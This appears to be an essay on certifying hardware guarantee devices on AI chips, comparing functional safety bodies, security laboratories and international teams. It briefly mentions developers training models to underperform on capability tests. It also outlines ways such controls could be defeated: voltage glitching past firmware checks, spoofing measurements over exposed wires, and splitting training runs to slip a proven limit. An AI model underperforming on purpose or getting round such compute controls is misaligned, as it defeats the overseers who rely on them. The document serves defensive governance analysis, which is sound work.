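Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are closer to something an engineer could build. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. The first is a small "guarantee processor" that inspects what goes in and out of the chip and can block the chip if its owner breaks a rule. The second is a sealed enclosure around both that erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The processor might also require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if none arrives.

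Another design spreads the control across the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for thousands of tiny blocks, each of which checks a licence and can switch off the circuits around it. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. But the blocks would have no protective enclosure of their own.

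The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, but that the technology was not ready for deployment. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering of computation as still needing research and development. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that, once a chip maker starts work, chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, that would happen between 2030 and 2034.

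The tools available to companies now mostly report information instead of enforcing limits. Nvidia will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia chips for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) states that similar checks detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

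Petrie and Aarne suggest certifying the devices through a process like FIPS 140-3, the North American scheme for testing cryptographic hardware. For agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want an international body to standardise the design and oversee production. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, except that the hardware would make the decision automatically. None of these designers proposes certification to IEC 61508.

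### What carries over from functional safety

Guarantee processors will break down like other electronics, and functional safety assessors know how to deal with that. An FMEDA would show which faults disable the limit without anyone noticing. Petrie and Aarne also borrow a remedy from functional safety, in which several processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions and compare results. With three processors, the device could follow the majority, as the Tricon does.

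The required failure rate depends on the rule, though. If the processor has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a data centre with 100,000 of them will have one such failure about every six weeks. If the rule limits the size of training runs, this hardly matters, because a forbidden run would need thousands of chips. If the rule is that a powerful model must never leave the protected hardware, one failed device may be enough to break it, although a thief would still have to find that device. A SIL describes one safety function, so it would not reflect this difference.

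AI chips also have a convenient safe state, which is off. An expiring licence works like the spring on the gas vessel's shut-off valve, because the chip stops unless somebody renews the licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the operator of a monitored data centre can always cut the power as a last resort. If a hospital or an electricity grid depended on the AI, however, a sudden stop could itself be dangerous, and the assessor would have to treat the chip more like a reactor cooling pump.

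Change control from functional safety also suits these devices well, because a device that accepts new rules needs the same change records and lists of approved versions as a safety PLC. In the FlexHEG design, the hardware would enforce part of this control by rejecting any update unless enough of the designated parties had approved it.

### An opponent who chooses the moment

Functional safety assessors ask how likely a fault is. This makes little sense if somebody is trying to cause it.

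Petrie and Aarne describe an attack called voltage glitching. When a chip starts, it checks the cryptographic signature on its firmware. An attacker who briefly disturbs the supply voltage during the check can make it pass and load firmware without the limits. Suppose the chip is vulnerable for one microsecond each time it starts, and it starts once a day. The chance that a random voltage dip falls within that microsecond is about one in 100 billion, so an FMEDA could reasonably ignore it. But an attacker can try thousands of times, adjusting the timing until the attack works.

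PFDavg has the same problem, because it averages over emergencies that come at random times, while an opponent who knows when the protection is down will wait for that moment. Statistical testing fails as well. Three thousand successful test demands are strong evidence about how the device will handle the next ordinary demand, but very weak evidence about how it will handle one that an expert has designed to defeat it. A software attack that works on one device may also work on every copy.

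An attacker could also exploit the safe state. A plant owner dislikes spurious shutdowns because they cost money, but a hostile state might want to cause them in a rival's data centres. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that destructive tamper responses could let an attacker disable hardware. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. If a design compares processors from different manufacturers and requires all of them to agree, one sabotaged processor could stop the chip. A certifier would have to show that the device stops the chip when it should and that an outsider cannot trigger a shutdown.

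IEC 61508 leaves security methods to other standards. The security standard that TÜV Rheinland applied to the Tricon CX would help against network attacks, but it assumes that the plant's owner wants the protection to work. The owner of an AI chip may have a strong reason to defeat the device that enforces its limits, and can work on it for months in a private building.

The second assumption is that someone other than the certifier can work out a safe limit. The assessor of a safety PLC can leave the plant's engineers to calculate the gas vessel's limit of 25 bar from the strength of the steel. No comparable calculation shows how much computation makes an AI model dangerous, and better training methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. A certifier could confirm that a device enforces a limit of 10²⁶ operations without any evidence that this limit makes anyone safer.

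### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the certifier

A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification could replace a large part of the software assessment. Suppose the specification is that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations without a licence. With a valid proof that the program enforces this limit, the certifier doesn't have to infer the quality of the code from review minutes and test plans, or trust whoever wrote the proof, even if that was an AI. It only has to examine the specification, the proof checker and the assumptions behind the proof. AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs since 2023, so the proofs are becoming less expensive to produce.

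The specification remains the hardest part. In this example, a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, save the model and start a "new" run from it. The proof would still be valid, because the specification did not define a run. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. They suggest starting with precise requirements, such as blocking access to a computer without valid credentials, and leaving "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. Petrie and colleagues consider rules based on tests of a model's abilities, but warn that developers might train a model to underperform on them, and that preventing this is an unsolved problem.

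The proof must also match the hardware. It normally assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, and a voltage glitch breaks that assumption even if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. That is a good reason to want proofs, but a proof covers only the machine as modeled, and a real chip also has heat, stray voltages and radio emissions. Tegmark and Omohundro list a mathematical framework for such hardware among the problems still to solve.

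The chip could also be sabotaged during manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to prevent this and finds that no single technique is sufficient. An attacker might hide a malicious circuit in a block that the designer bought from another firm, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging, and a software update cannot repair any of these.

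Aarne and Petrie propose to test about one finished device in 1,000, including detailed imaging of some of the chips. The chance that at least one of n compromised devices lands in the sample is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that a random sample includes at least one compromised device is 63 per cent if 1,000 devices are compromised, but only 1 per cent if ten are. Inspectors would also have to recognise the defect. Sampling can therefore help detect large-scale cheating, but it is nearly useless when only a few devices are compromised.

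The last gap is tampering with a device after delivery. Aarne and Petrie say that formal verification works much better for program logic than for physical enclosures, whose design is a less established science. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

### Security evaluation

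Security laboratories already test products against deliberate attack, mainly under two schemes. One is Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) that can apply to almost any product. A group of buyers or a government can write a "protection profile", which lists the threats and the protections a type of product needs. A licensed laboratory examines a product and tries to break it, and a national authority reviews the results and issues the certificate. The attack tests have five levels, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Buyers or a government could write a protection profile for AI enforcement devices under the existing scheme, but they would need to agree on its contents.

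FIPS 140-3 is narrower and covers cryptographic modules. Of its four levels, Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs, while Level 4 requires a complete envelope that detects an intrusion and erases the keys. The US standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner run the validation programme. According to NIST's *IUT List* (2026), the manufacturer chooses a laboratory, which tests the module and submits a report to the programme.

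AI chips have begun to appear in both schemes, at modest levels. Corsec, Nvidia's certification consultant, reports a FIPS Level 2 validation for the H100 in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. *Axelera AI Integrates Kudelski Secure Enclave into Europa Edge AI Platform* (Cox, 2026) describes an AI chip with a security component said to withstand attacks at AVA_VAN.3. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices, from two manufacturers, at FIPS Level 4 in early 2025. They say engineers would have to adapt this kind of protection to the shape and high heat output of AI hardware.

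Like certificates for safety controllers, these certificates have exclusions. NIST's *Certificate #4938*, a typical example, covers an encryption module for data storage. It lists "non-invasive security" and "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable, and gives no assurance about keys that users load from outside. Similarly, a FIPS validation of an AI chip shows that the chip protects its keys to a stated level, but not that it counts its operations correctly or refuses to run a forbidden program.

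Validation is also slow. Validating an Amazon data-centre security chip took 377 days, including time in the queue, and finished in June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. If a guarantee processor needed new firmware every three months, and the first update took that long to validate, the fourth would be due before the first was approved. The certifier would have to review and approve a small fixed core thoroughly and let the manufacturer change the rest under supervision, much as exida let Emerson's team release modifications to the DeltaV SIS.

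Certified payment terminals show how a security evaluation can go wrong. In 2008 researchers at the University of Cambridge examined two models of terminal that British shoppers used to enter their card PINs, both of which had passed security evaluations. In one, the researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in a compartment that users could open and reached the wire that carried data from the card. This let them read the card details and the PIN. The terminal's tamper sensors did not protect that wire.

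*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) discusses a payment terminal that the British banks' association had described as "Common Criteria evaluated". The phrase sounds like "certified", but a laboratory had evaluated the terminal under the banks' own arrangements, and the national authority had not reviewed the result. The evaluation report was secret, so neither shops nor customers could find out what the laboratory had tested. The incentives were also poor, because manufacturers paid for the evaluations and the customers who could lose money from a weak terminal had no say in them.

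An AI enforcement device could fail in the same way as the terminal. If the guarantee processor gets its measurements over an exposed wire, an attacker can falsify them without breaching even an excellent enclosure. Petrie and Aarne see this risk in plug-in designs and prefer a design in which all data must pass through the guarantee processor. The laboratory would have to evaluate the complete server, not only the part with the tamper sensors.

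Laboratories also rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it requires. AI may make some of these ratings obsolete. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, with safeguards off, no active defenders and some extra starting access, had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. That test involved no physical tampering, but if AI makes expertise easier to obtain, many attackers could carry out an attack that a laboratory had rated as beyond most of them. Certificates for these devices would need to expire quickly, and the devices would need regular new attack tests.

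### Standards and laws under way

Most current work on AI and functional safety concerns the reverse case, in which an AI carries out a safety function. The new EU machinery rule, for example, requires an outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving" machine learning. This would clearly cover a camera that stops a robot when it recognises a person and keeps learning in use. It is less clear whether the rule covers a neural network that the manufacturer freezes before sale. The rule would not require a notified body to assess AI enforcement devices, because a guarantee processor with fixed rules is not self-evolving and an AI chip in a data centre is not a machine component.

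ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing functional safety standards for Class I, and those standards plus additional methods for Class II. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report also distinguishes uses of AI by how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

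The classes would matter if an enforcement device itself used AI. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. If the same error rate applied to missed training runs, the software would miss one in 20, which is within the range for SIL 1. Nobody has systematically tested how it performs when the operator disguises the training as other work. A device that simply counts operations would be much easier to certify.

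The certification bodies are gaining experience with AI. Several TÜV companies set up a joint venture, the TÜV AI.Lab, in 2023 to develop tests for AI systems. UL's standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products such as driverless cars. When exida assessed Codethink's Linux system, it faced the related problem of judging a very large program without the usual development records. This work helps prepare assessors to judge AI in a product, but it gives them little practice in attacking hardware.

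In the United States, the most relevant proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling of AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for the annual defence bill in November 2026. The industry association Nvidia belongs to called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it.

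Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. This could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit. The objection is sound, and the remedy is unannounced visits, which the EU adopted for medical devices. The mechanism would show whether someone had diverted a chip, but it would not limit what the chip computes.

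### The candidates compared

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly do the work:

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access | Trust between rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety bodies | Strong on faults and change control, weaker on attacks | Manufacturer pays | Good, under confidentiality agreements | Limited |
| Security laboratories | Strong on attacks and enclosures | Manufacturer usually pays, a government reviews | Good, under confidentiality agreements | Mostly among allies |
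| State institutes | Strong on AI and cyberattacks | Independent of the manufacturer, but not of their government | Depends on law or voluntary agreements | Low |
| AI auditors | Strong on AI models and companies' practices, weaker on hardware | Depends on who pays | Depends on the AI company | Low |
| Joint international teams | Would have to recruit specialists | Each state's experts watch the others | Would need an agreement between states | Highest |

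For rules within one country, a security laboratory with government review is the best starting point. The laboratory has the scarcest skill, breaking into hardware, and the review means a second party checks its work before the device is certified. A functional safety assessor should examine the device's fault behaviour and updates. One group may have both kinds of staff, as TÜV NORD does, since it assesses functional safety and owns a Common Criteria laboratory. To reduce the pressure on the laboratory to be lenient, the government should choose it or pay it from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

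AI auditors would mostly use such certificates rather than issue them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside audits of leading AI companies, lists hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity and configuration, as one way to verify a company's claims. The auditor can check the signature but has to rely on someone else's judgement that the chip cannot sign a false statement. State institutes can try attacks that a private laboratory could not afford or would not be allowed to attempt, and they could define the threats in a protection profile.

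None of this would satisfy a rival state. China and Russia do not belong to the Common Criteria recognition agreement, and the American and Canadian governments are behind FIPS 140-3. A rival would have some reason for suspicion. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The Chinese and American governments would each have to consider whether a device the other had approved contained a hidden off-switch. The TÜVs, which are German companies, work in both countries but cannot protect either government from the other's intelligence service.

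A joint team handles this better because the states don't have to trust a single certifier. Aarne and Petrie would place a representative of each bloc in the factories and let independent parties test finished devices. Each bloc could also make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would work only if the processors' outputs matched. Exploiting a hidden weakness in one processor would then achieve little. A mistake in the specification would still affect both processors, and the blocs would need an enclosure that both trusted.

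The manufacturer's trade secrets are a serious obstacle to certification. Anyone can examine an open-source guarantee processor, but Nvidia will not readily show foreign inspectors the rest of its chip. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification authorities and ways to share manufacturing data without revealing secrets, but neither exists at the necessary scale.

It may be easier to design a device that requires less trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and computes a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves. Simple optical splitters let the operator check that the inspectors receive only fingerprints. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility,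 which checks it without showing it to them. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, a check of 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of revealing this. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, so no certifier has to vouch for one. But inspectors must make sure that no other cable or transmitter carries data out of the building, and the device only records violations and does not prevent them.

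Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that makes tampering visible, on the model of nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can break. That is a realistic goal for a joint team if a violation takes thousands of chips and many months, because inspectors have time to notice and governments to respond. It does not work for a rule that a single broken device can defeat, such as a ban on copying a dangerous model out of a data centre, because the copy would be gone by the time inspectors found the damaged seal. None of the five candidates could honestly certify today that a device would stop a determined state from copying the model.
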